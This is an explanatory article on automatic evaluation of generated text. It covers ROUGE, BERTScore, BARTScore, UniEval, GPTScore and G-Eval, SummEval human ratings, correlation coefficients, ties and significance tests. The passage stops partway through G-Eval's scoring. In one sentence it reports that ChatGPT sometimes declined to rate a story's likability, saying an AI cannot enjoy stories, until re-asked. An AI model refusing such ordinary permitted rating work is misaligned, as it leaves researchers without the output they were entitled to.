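# G-Eval and prompt-based scoring of generated text: does it track human judgement better than reference-based metrics?

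## What are prompt-based evaluators, and which metrics are they compared with?

A prompt-based evaluator is a large language model that rates a piece of text according to written instructions. Researchers use these evaluators, instead of paying human readers, to score the output of systems that summarise articles, answer in conversations or write stories. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the standard versions, in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 fills in a short form with a score for one quality of the text at a time.

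Prompt-based evaluators, which ask a chat model to judge a text, are compared with two older kinds of automatic metric. A reference-based metric scores a text by its similarity to an example that a person wrote, called the reference. A reference-free metric needs no such example and usually compares the text with its source.

### Why generated text is hard to score

A spelling test has an answer key. A summary doesn't. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of the field, put the difficulty down to two things: there is no single correct output, and several criteria of quality apply at once. A small invented example shows how much trouble this causes. The article reads:

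The city council voted on Tuesday to close Harbour Bridge for repairs after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. The work will begin in May and last about six weeks. Buses will use the tunnel until the bridge reopens.

An editor writes the reference summary: "The council will close Harbour Bridge in May for six weeks of repairs." Two systems then produce these candidates:

- Candidate A: "Repair work starting in May will shut the crossing for about a month and a half."
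- Candidate B: "The council will close Harbour Bridge in March for six weeks of repairs."

A is a faithful paraphrase. B copies the editor's wording almost exactly but gets the month wrong, the detail that matters most to commuters.

Human judges usually rate such texts on several qualities separately. The standard set for summaries comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, a collection of human ratings of machine-written news summaries. Judges gave each summary a mark from 1 to 5 on four quality dimensions:

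- *Coherence* concerns the sentences taken together. They should build on one another into an organised whole and not just pile up related information.
- *Consistency* is factual agreement with the source. Every statement in the summary should follow from the article, and invented facts cost marks.
- *Fluency* concerns each sentence on its own: grammar, capitalisation, formatting.
- *Relevance* is the choice of content. The summary should carry the important information and nothing redundant.

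The same summary can get very different scores for fluency and consistency. Fabbri and colleagues print several summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One ends a sentence with "camera camera camera", and the expert judges gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency and a full 5.0 for consistency. Another says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" and got 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency. Candidate B is like the second summary, because its grammar is correct and its only fault is a false statement.

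### Counting shared words: ROUGE

ROUGE, the default metric for summaries since the 2000s, counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with the reference. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "Harbour Bridge" is a 2-gram. ROUGE-N is the fraction of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the candidate:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \,\in\, \text{reference n-grams}} \text{count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g \,\in\, \text{reference n-grams}} \text{count}(g)}$$

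Here count(*g*) is how many times the n-gram *g* occurs in the reference, and count_match(*g*) is how many of those occurrences the candidate matches, using each of its own n-grams at most once. The score is a recall, the fraction of the reference's n-grams that the candidate matches. Dividing the same number of matches by the number of n-grams in the candidate gives precision, and most software also reports F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

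ROUGE-L replaces fixed-length runs with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For a reference *x* and a candidate *x̂* of |*x*| and |*x̂*| words:

$$R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{|x|}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(x,\hat{x})}{|\hat{x}|}, \qquad F_L = \frac{2 R_L P_L}{R_L + P_L}$$

Now the bridge. The reference has 13 words. Candidate A has 16 and shares five of them with the reference: "in", "May", "will", "the" and "for". Its ROUGE-1 recall is 5/13 = 0.38, its precision 5/16 = 0.31 and its F1 0.34. Candidate B has 13 words and shares 12, so recall, precision and F1 all come to 12/13 = 0.92. The summary with the wrong month wins by a mile, and the other variants don't rescue the paraphrase:

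| F1 score | Candidate A (faithful) | Candidate B (wrong month) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.92 |

Some versions of ROUGE strip word endings first, so that "repair" matches "repairs". That raises A's ROUGE-1 recall to 6/13, which is still only half of B's. Even then, "may" counts for one thirteenth of the score, the same as "of", and every synonym counts as a miss.

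I picked the example to make ROUGE look bad, of course, but real outputs do this too.

 

A single similarity score cannot convey separate judgements of a text's fluency, consistency and coherence. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a machine-generated summary about the footballer Harry Kane. Its three sentences have little connection to each other, and one says he was "released from the awards ceremony". The summary's ROUGE-1 score is 0.44, higher than another candidate summary's. Expert judges gave it 1.00 for fluency, 0.25 for consistency and 0.00 for coherence (marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

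### Matching meanings: BERTScore and MoverScore

The obvious fix is to compare meanings instead of spellings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two word-matching metrics from machine translation, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence repeats more of the reference's words.

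BERTScore runs both texts through BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The vector depends on the surrounding sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. The metric then takes each token in one text, finds the most similar token in the other, and averages these best similarities. With vectors scaled to length 1, the similarity of two tokens (the cosine of the angle between their vectors) is simply their inner product. Call it *s*<sub>ij</sub> for token *i* of the reference and token *j* of the candidate. For a reference of *m* tokens and a candidate of *n* tokens:

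$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall *R* starts from the reference's tokens, and precision *P* starts from the candidate's. An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version that sets zero at the average score for a million pairs of random sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing how the texts rank.

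Candidate A should score higher, since "shut" can now match "close" and "crossing" can match "Bridge". But B's score should stay high too. The best match for "May" in B is "March", and month names occur in such similar contexts that their vectors are probably close together. If that pair had a similarity of 0.9 and the twelve shared words each scored 1 (both figures invented), B's recall would be 12.9/13, or 0.99. Rare-word weighting would do little to lower this, because it gives more weight to a pair that already has a high similarity.

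MoverScore (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) measures the smallest total distance needed to move the embeddings of one text onto those of the other. It can split a word's weight among several related words, whereas BERTScore matches each word only to its nearest one.

### Likelihood and trained yes/no questions

Around 2021, a different way of scoring summaries became popular, which rates a summary higher if a language model is more likely to write it. Language models produce text one token at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can feed in a finished summary and compute how likely the model was to write it.

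Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, did this with BART, a model that learned to write by restoring damaged text. For an input text *x* and an output text *y* of *m* tokens, the score is a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \theta)$$

Here, θ denotes the model's parameters and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> the tokens before position *t*. All weights *w*<sub>t</sub> are equal, and with weights of 1/*m* the score is the average log probability per token. Log probabilities are never positive, so scores closer to zero are better.

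The score measures different things depending on which text is the input and which is the output. The source-to-summary direction, the only one that needs no reference, estimates faithfulness, and Yuan and colleagues also use it for coherence and fluency. The reference-to-summary direction measures precision. The summary-to-reference direction measures recall, since a summary that covers the content should make the reference easy to produce.

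Likelihood only partly catches the wrong month. Given the article, BART should assign "March" a low probability after "in". Suppose that probability is 0.01 and each of B's other twelve words gets 0.5. B's average log-probability is then −0.99. If the looser wording of A gets 0.2 per word, A averages −1.61, and B still scores higher. With these made-up figures, the probability of "March" would have to fall to about three in a million for the two candidates to tie. A likelihood score drops for unexpected wording whether or not it is false, and a free paraphrase contains plenty of unexpected wording.

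UniEval, the metric that Zhong and colleagues proposed, asks a question instead. The input contains the summary, the article and a line such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the score is the share of probability that goes to "Yes":

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Changing the question changes which dimension is scored. The input can also include the reference, though UniEval omits it for dimensions that don't depend on one, such as consistency.

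UniEval uses T5, a small model by later standards, which had to be trained for the task. Zhong and colleagues lacked a large set of human ratings, so they made their own training examples. They used reference summaries as good examples and altered them with simple rules to make bad ones. For coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary, and for relevance they replaced several. For consistency, they changed names and numbers, inserted antonyms or pruned the syntax. For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. They first trained the model on roughly 185,000 yes/no questions from related tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and then on 30,000 examples per dimension, half good and half bad. Candidate B, a reference with one altered detail, is close to what the consistency training was meant to teach the model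 to detect.

BARTScore needs no human judgements for training, and UniEval learned from the spoiled references. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the group of metrics that includes these two as learning from human ratings of summary quality.

GPTScore, from Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, returns to likelihood but uses much larger models and adds an instruction:

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T(d,a,S), \theta)$$

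This is BARTScore's formula with a prompt in place of the bare input. The template *T* combines a description of the task *d*, a definition of the quality being scored *a*, and the context *S*, which may be the article or a reference. To score fluency, the metric prompts the model to generate "a fluent and grammatical summary" of the text and computes how probable the candidate *h* is as the continuation. Scoring a new quality requires only a new sentence in the prompt, with no training. Fu and colleagues tested 22 qualities on 19 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

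The drawback is that the instruction affects the score only indirectly. The model is asked to write fluent text rather than to judge whether the candidate is fluent, and the score depends on how much that instruction changes the probabilities of the candidate's words.

### Asking for a rating

A prompt-based evaluator, in the strict sense, prompts a language model to rate a text, for example to score a summary's consistency with its source article from 1 to 5, and uses the model's reply as the score. Liu and colleagues distinguish G-Eval from GPTScore on this basis, calling G-Eval form-filling and GPTScore conditional generation. Gao and colleagues add that the prompts resemble the guidelines given to human raters, whereas likelihood and embedding metrics need a further step to turn the model's internals into a score.

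The two approaches are easy to confuse because both may use probabilities. BARTScore and GPTScore use the probability of *the summary's own words*, while UniEval and G-Eval use the probability of *an answer about the summary*, which G-Eval averages over the possible scores. In the bridge example, a likelihood metric lowers A's score for the word "crossing". That word is irrelevant to a question about consistency, which should instead lead the model to compare the months, though whether it does so depends on the model.

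Prompting a model for a rating is also more practical than likelihood scoring when the model is closed. Likelihood scoring requires the probability the model assigns to every token in the evaluated text, and companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities. A rating requires only the model's reply. Unlike ROUGE, a prompted model can also explain its rating.

In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of prompting a model to score a storyline. For the "Explicit Score", they described both ends of a 0-to-100 scale and asked ChatGPT to score the storyline on it. For the "Implicit Score", they asked whether the storyline was well written and consistent with its opening, then calculated the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They used the implicit method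 because they worried that a model might use numbers erratically when the prompt doesn't tie particular scores to particular faults. ChatGPT didn't expose its probabilities at the time, so they had to use older OpenAI models for this method, and even those gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

In early 2023, several groups began asking language models to rate text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit GEMBA, by Kocmi and Federmann, as the pioneer. GEMBA had GPT models score translations from 0 to 100, with or without a reference. Wang and colleagues wrote one prompt to cover many kinds of text. Gao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance, faithfulness, fluency and coherence, which is nearly the same as the SummEval questionnaire.

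The most literal version of prompt-based evaluation is the "LLM evaluation" in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), which gives the model the same instructions, samples and questions that human raters get. Human raters pick a number from 1 to 5, whereas the model answers in free text and a few simple rules extract the number.

Chiang and Lee tested prompt-based scoring on stories and on sentences altered to fool classifiers, not on summaries. Three English teachers and four language models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers rated the human stories higher on all four, as did ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, the strongest models in the test. Two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, did not clearly rate either set higher.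 The test was easy because GPT-2's stories were poor, but it showed that being able to follow instructions was not enough to make a model a usable rater. ChatGPT sometimes answered that an AI cannot enjoy a story instead of rating likability, so the researchers repeated the request until it produced a number.

The raters also used the scale differently. The teachers gave the human-written stories an average of 3.78 for likability, while text-davinci-003 gave them 3.99 and ChatGPT gave them 2.44. Chiang and Lee argue that such gaps are harmless as long as the same evaluator scores every system in a comparison. That seems right for ranking systems, but the gaps mean that a 4 from one backbone model (the language model that an evaluator runs on) is not equivalent to a 4 from another.

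## How is agreement with human judgement measured?

Researchers test a metric by running it on texts that people have already rated and checking how well the two sets of scores agree. This is called meta-evaluation. For summaries, they usually take the human ratings from SummEval and measure agreement with a correlation coefficient. There are several coefficients and several ways to apply each one, and the choice can change which metric ranks highest.

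### The SummEval ratings

Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from the test set of CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point summaries. They took summaries of each article from 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Most of the systems write their own sentences, while a few copy sentences from the article.

Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on the four quality dimensions. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in a senior thesis. Raters saw the article with five summaries at a time in random order, and every batch included the reference summary so that all batches had one summary in common.

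The raters did not agree very well at first. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed by more than 2 points. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked their score; otherwise all three did. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71. They could see each other's earlier scores during this round, so some of the gain may come from experts moving their scores towards the average, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

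The average crowd and expert scores were almost uncorrelated, even though both groups rated the same summaries with the same instructions. Fabbri and colleagues therefore compared metrics with the expert scores only, and later work has mostly done the same. "The human score" of a SummEval summary usually means the average of three expert scores.

For reference-based metrics, Fabbri and colleagues used the original CNN/DailyMail reference for each article and ten from an earlier project, 11 in total. A faithful paraphrase is more likely to match one of 11 references than a single reference, so ROUGE results with 11 references are not directly comparable to results with one.

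### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Suppose a metric gives text *i* the score *x*<sub>i</sub> and humans give it *y*<sub>i</sub>, for *n* texts. The three common correlation coefficients all run from −1 to 1.

**Pearson's *r*** measures how close the points come to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

**Spearman's *ρ*** is Pearson's *r* applied to ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, it simplifies to the following, where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of text *i*:

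$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

**Kendall's *τ*** looks at pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the metric and the humans put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. The version in most summarisation papers is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

*C* and *D* count the concordant and discordant pairs, *T*<sub>x</sub> counts pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and *T*<sub>y</sub> counts pairs tied only in the human scores.

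If humans score four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric scores them 10, 11, 12, 90, both rank the summaries in the same order, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations equal 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.79 because the points are far from a straight line. This difference matters to someone who wants to know how much better one summary is than another, but not to someone who only wants to know which is better.

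### Ties

Language models that answer on a 1-to-5 scale give many texts the same score. Tau-b handles these ties slightly oddly, because it can rate a metric with ties above one that gives every text a different score. If humans rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4, a metric that scores them 2, 2, 3, 3 gets a tau-b of 0.82, while one that scores them 2, 1, 3, 4 gets 0.67.

There are six pairs. The scores 2, 2, 3, 3 put four of them in the right order and leave two tied, so

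$$\tau_b = \frac{4 - 0}{\sqrt{(4+0+2)(4+0+0)}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{24}} = 0.82$$

The scores 2, 1, 3, 4 order five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The metric that orders more pairs correctly gets the lower correlation.

| | Scores 2, 2, 3, 3 | Scores 2, 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 4 | 5 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 0 | 1 |
| Tied pairs | 2 | 0 |
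| Kendall's tau-b | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Tau-b gives the coarser scores a lead of 0.15, which one could defend on the grounds that failing to rank a pair is better than ranking it wrongly. But a user who has to choose one summary from each pair would need to guess on the two tied pairs, and would get one of them right on average. That makes five pairs right and one wrong, the same as with the other metric.

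Another problem is that tau-b gives no credit for reproducing a human tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of translation metrics, gives an example in which humans score six texts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A metric that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. A metric that scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gets six pairs wrong, because it gives different scores to the four texts that humans scored equally. The two metrics have almost the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77.

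Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau-b with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs on which the metric agrees with the humans. A tie counts as correct only if the humans tie too. The two metrics score 0.93 and 0.60 on this measure. Pairwise accuracy is unfair to metrics with finely graded scores, which almost never tie, so the researchers add a procedure that turns small differences in a metric's scores into ties before the comparison.

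Ties matter quite a lot for two of SummEval's dimensions, consistency and fluency. Averaging three experts' scores on a five-point scale gives only 13 possible values, and most summaries of this period were grammatical and accurate. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, report a tie ratio in the human scores of 0.67 for consistency and 0.53 for fluency, against 0.13 for relevance and 0.10 for coherence. Among the metrics, ROUGE-1 had a tie ratio of 0.02 across their datasets, while GPT-4 Turbo with a 1-to-5 scale had 0.45, which fell to 0.18 when they averaged ten sampled answers from the model.

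If a metric gives every summary of an article the same score, the correlation for that article is undefined because the formula divides by zero. In practice, researchers leave the article out of the average. A metric's average correlation can therefore rise when it gives tied scores to all the summaries of an article it would otherwise rank poorly. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a strong translation metric's scores into a few buckets, and its average correlation rose by a large margin as the difficult cases dropped out.

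### Dataset, summary and system level

SummEval's scores form a grid of 16 systems by 100 articles, and there are three common ways to compute a correlation from it. Let *x*<sub>ij</sub> and *y*<sub>ij</sub> be the metric's score and the human score for system *i* on article *j*, with *N* systems and *M* articles.

- *Dataset level*: put all *N* × *M* summaries in one list and compute a single correlation.
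- *Summary level*: compute a correlation among the *N* summaries of each article, then average over the articles.
- *System level*: average each system's scores over all articles, then compute one correlation across the *N* averages.

$$r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \text{corr}_i\,(x_{ij},\, y_{ij}), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}_i\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_j y_{ij}\right)$$

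The names vary between papers. "Global" means dataset level, and "input level" and "document level" both mean summary level.

An invented example shows how much agreement with human judgement can differ between levels. Three systems, P, Q and R, each summarise three articles, and humans give P a 2, Q a 3 and R a 4 on every article. Each cell lists the scores of P, Q and R in that order.

| | Humans | Metric X | Metric Y |
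|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 20, 50, 80 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Article 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 60, 50, 40 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Article 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 60, 50, 40 | 70, 80, 90 |
| System average | 2, 3, 4 | 46.7, 50, 53.3 | 40, 50, 60 |
| **Pearson, dataset level** | | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| **Pearson, summary level** | | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Pearson, system level** | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Metric X puts the summaries in reverse order on two articles out of three. On the third, it orders them correctly, with score gaps large enough to put the system averages in the right order too. Its correlation with human judgement is therefore perfect at the system level but negative at the summary level. Metric Y orders the summaries correctly on every article, but its scores rise from one article to the next, perhaps because some articles are easier to match. This rise lowers the correlation only at the dataset level.

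A metric's correlation with human ratings can depend on the level at which it is calculated. *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan, 2023) compares metrics with human ratings of summaries of Yelp reviews. For coverage of the right topics, BARTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 at the system level and 0.22 at the summary level, while MoverScore had −0.10 and 0.14. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate whether replies in a conversation were grounded in a given fact. For one set of ratings, the Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.31 across the whole dataset and 0.69 when calculated within each conversation and then averaged.

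The right level depends on how the metric will be used. A developer choosing between two summarisers needs agreement at the system level. Someone picking the best of several summaries of one article needs it at the summary level. Someone discarding every summary below a fixed score needs it at the dataset level, because the cutoff has to mean the same thing for every article.

System-level correlations tend to be the highest, since averaging over 100 articles cancels much of the noise. But they rest on only 16 points, so a couple of unusual systems can dominate them. In the expert ratings listed by Fabbri and colleagues (17 entries, because one model appears in two versions), two systems average 3.27 and 3.40 for consistency, while all the others lie between 4.25 and 4.99. A "metric" that gave those two systems a 0 and everything else a 1 would have a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.94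 and a tau-b of 0.47.

Gao and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by ranking 32 metrics on SummEval with 12 measures, which combined the three coefficients with the three levels above and a fourth that compares one system's outputs across articles. No two measures ranked the metrics identically, and changing the level made more difference than changing the coefficient. They also split each of their datasets in half at random and checked whether both halves ranked the metrics alike. Dataset-level Pearson was the most stable, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.77 between the halves, and system-level Spearman and Kendall were the least stable at 0.49. However, a stable measure is of little use to a developer who wants to rank systems if it measures something else.

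### What does a correlation of 0.5 tell a user?

When there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.5 means that the metric orders 75% of pairs as humans do and 25% the other way round. With 16 systems there are 120 pairs, so the metric would match human judgement on 90 of them. Guessing at random would match it on about 60.

A Pearson correlation of 0.5 indicates weaker agreement than a Kendall correlation of 0.5, so two papers that report the same number can be describing metrics of rather different quality. With a Pearson correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from the metric's scores accounts for a quarter of the variance in the human scores (0.5 squared). If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the metric puts about two pairs in three in the same order as the human scores.

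A correlation of 0.5 with human ratings on SummEval is ordinary by current standards. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports Pearson correlations for seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance, 0.48 to 0.58 for coherence, 0.45 to 0.60 for fluency and 0.55 to 0.75 for consistency.

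The 25% of pairs that a metric gets wrong are mostly the close ones, which matters because researchers rarely need a metric to tell a good system from a terrible one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recomputed Kendall correlations on SummEval using only pairs of systems with similar metric scores. BERTScore's correlation fell from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth. ROUGE-1's fell from 0.45 to 0.08 for systems less than half a ROUGE point apart, and half a point was the average improvement that recent papers were reporting over earlier systems. There are few such close pairs, so these figures are rough, but a good overall correlation clearly doesn't justify drawing conclusions from small gains in a metric's score.

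The correlation itself may also be uncertain. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew systems and articles at random from SummEval, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation each time. The 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 might order between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly.

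Finally, correlation doesn't measure how close a metric's scores are to human scores. If every score a metric gives rose by one point, all three coefficients would stay the same. In *FindLink* (2026), a study of AI systems that assess connections between scientific findings, a language model's average scores for 12 systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the human averages. Yet humans gave one system 3.48 out of 5, while the model gave it 2.25. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found both a weak correlation and a large bias in Llama-3-8B's ratings. They had a correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, differed from them by 27.7 points on average, and were too high by an average of 23.0 points.

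Checking whether a metric gives the right marks, and not just the right order, requires looking at the average error or a measure of exact agreement. Cohen's kappa, for example, measures how often two raters choose the same label, corrected for chance. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 language models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 also passed a test of whether their kappa was comparable to that between humans.

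### Comparing two metrics with Williams's test

If metric X has a correlation of 0.50 with human scores and metric Y has 0.45 on the same summaries, the gap could be due to chance. An ordinary test for the difference between two correlations assumes they come from separate samples, but here both involve the same texts and human ratings. Williams's test accounts for this by including the correlation between the two metrics. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, pointed out that machine translation researchers generally did not test such gaps, and Williams's test later became common in that field.

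Write *r*<sub>XH</sub> and *r*<sub>YH</sub> for the Pearson correlations of the two metrics with the human scores, *r̄* for the average of those two, and *r*<sub>XY</sub> for the correlation between the metrics. With *n* texts:

$$t = (r_{XH} - r_{YH})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{XY})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \bar{r}^2(1-r_{XY})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_{XH}^2 - r_{YH}^2 - r_{XY}^2 + 2\,r_{XH}\,r_{YH}\,r_{XY}$$

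The larger *t* is, the harder it is to attribute the gap to chance. The threshold for significance comes from a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom.

With all 1,600 SummEval summaries, *t* must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If X and Y correlate at 0.8 with each other, the gap between 0.50 and 0.45 gives *t* = 3.66, well above that threshold. If they correlate at only 0.2, the same gap gives *t* = 1.91, just below it. Similar metrics tend to make the same errors, so a small but consistent advantage is easier to detect. With 16 system averages instead of 1,600 summaries, and a correlation of 0.8 between the metrics, *t* drops to 0.33 and the threshold rises to 2.16.

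Chiang and Lee used the test to compare versions of G-Eval's prompt on SummEval. They chose dataset-level Pearson because it gives one correlation over all the texts. A summary-level figure is an average of 100 correlations, and it isn't clear that the formula applies to an average.

The test assumes normally distributed scores, which SummEval's are not. It also treats the 1,600 summaries as independent, although they come from 16 systems and 100 articles, so it probably makes dataset-level differences look more certain than they are. The 2021 bootstrapping study supports this concern. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled the articles but kept the systems fixed, their 95% intervals contained the correlation for a fresh set of systems and articles only about 70% of the time.

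The same study also found the opposite failure, where a test misses a real difference between metrics. Deutsch and colleagues made a deliberately worse version of ROUGE-1 that used only a random part of each summary, and Williams's test almost never recognised the full version as better. They traced this to the modest correlations of summarisation metrics, since the test is much more sensitive when correlations are near 0.9, as they often are in translation.

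They recommend a permutation test instead. It puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores on about half of the summaries, chosen at random, and recomputes the gap between the two correlations. This is repeated many times, and the *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger gap than the real one. The test does not assume normal distributions, works at the summary and system levels, and detected the damaged ROUGE more often than the other tests they tried.

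## How does G-Eval turn a prompt into a score?

G-Eval first has a language model write a short list of instructions for judging one quality, such as coherence. The model then receives those instructions together with an article and its summary, and fills in a score. The final score is an average of all the scores the model might have given, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one.

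### The prompt and the form

The prompt that Liu and colleagues used for coherence has five parts, in this order:

1. *Task introduction.* The model will see one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric. It should read the instructions carefully and keep the document open while reviewing, which is advice for a person at a screen.
2. *Criterion.* Coherence runs from 1 to 5 and concerns the quality of all the sentences together. The definition is essentially SummEval's, and its wording goes back to the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation evaluations in the 2000s.
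3. *Evaluation steps.* Read the article and find its main topic and key points. Read the summary and check whether it covers them in a clear and logical order. Give a score from 1 to 5.
4. *The texts.* The article and then the summary, each under its own heading.
5. *The form.* The heading "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", and below it "Coherence:" with a blank.

Because the prompt ends with a blank after "Coherence:", the obvious way for a language model to continue it is with a digit. The score is then the first token of the reply, so a program can look up the probability of each digit at that position. If the model began with commentary, the digit would come later and would depend on that commentary.

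People write the task introduction and the criterion. Liu and colleagues then send both to the model, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list of steps. They call this "auto chain-of-thought" and use it because designing steps by hand for every task takes time.

The model's steps for coherence are not especially good. The second step partly checks whether the summary covers the article's key points, which is relevance, a separate dimension in SummEval. A well-organised summary of a minor detail deserves a high mark for coherence, but this step gives the model a reason to lower it. In the paper's overview diagram, the third step contradicts itself, with a scale that runs up to 10 but a top score of 5. The full prompt uses a scale of 1 to 5, so someone may have corrected the model's draft.

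Each quality has its own prompt. Rating all 1,600 SummEval summaries on four dimensions therefore takes 6,400 requests, plus four to write the steps.

The prompts for other tasks are rather different. The prompt for replies in a conversation uses a scale of 1 to 3 for engagingness and describes each score. The printed prompt for factual errors in summaries has no evaluation steps or form. It ends with a yes/no question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency, so it is closer to UniEval's questions than to the coherence prompt.

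### A chain of thought about the task, not the text

G-Eval's chain of thought is a list of evaluation steps that the model writes once per criterion, before it has seen any summary. The same list then goes into the prompt for every text. "Chain of thought" normally means that a model works through a particular problem in writing before it answers, such as writing out the intermediate sums for an arithmetic question.

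In the earlier bridge example, candidate B has the wrong month. The evaluation steps for consistency might include "compare each fact in the summary with the article", and they would be identical for candidates A and B. The model never writes "the article has May, but the summary has March" before choosing a score, so any such comparison has to happen inside the computation that produces a single digit. An evaluator that reasons about each text would write that sentence first and then rate the summary with the sentence in its context.

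Liu and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought can help explain the evaluation and its results. It explains the procedure, but it can't explain why one summary got a 2 and another a 5, because the model rated both using the same list of steps.

The engagingness prompt blurs the line a little, since its last step is to explain the rating briefly, while the form below it allows scores only. Even if the model did add an explanation, it would come after the score. Models write from left to right, so a later explanation cannot change a digit that is already there. (The steps themselves made only a small difference on SummEval: without them, G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with GPT-4 fell from 0.514 to 0.500.)

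### From probabilities to a score

Liu and colleagues found two problems with simply taking the digit in the blank as the score. On some tasks one digit dominates, often a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the scores barely vary. The models also nearly always answer in whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, which produces many ties.

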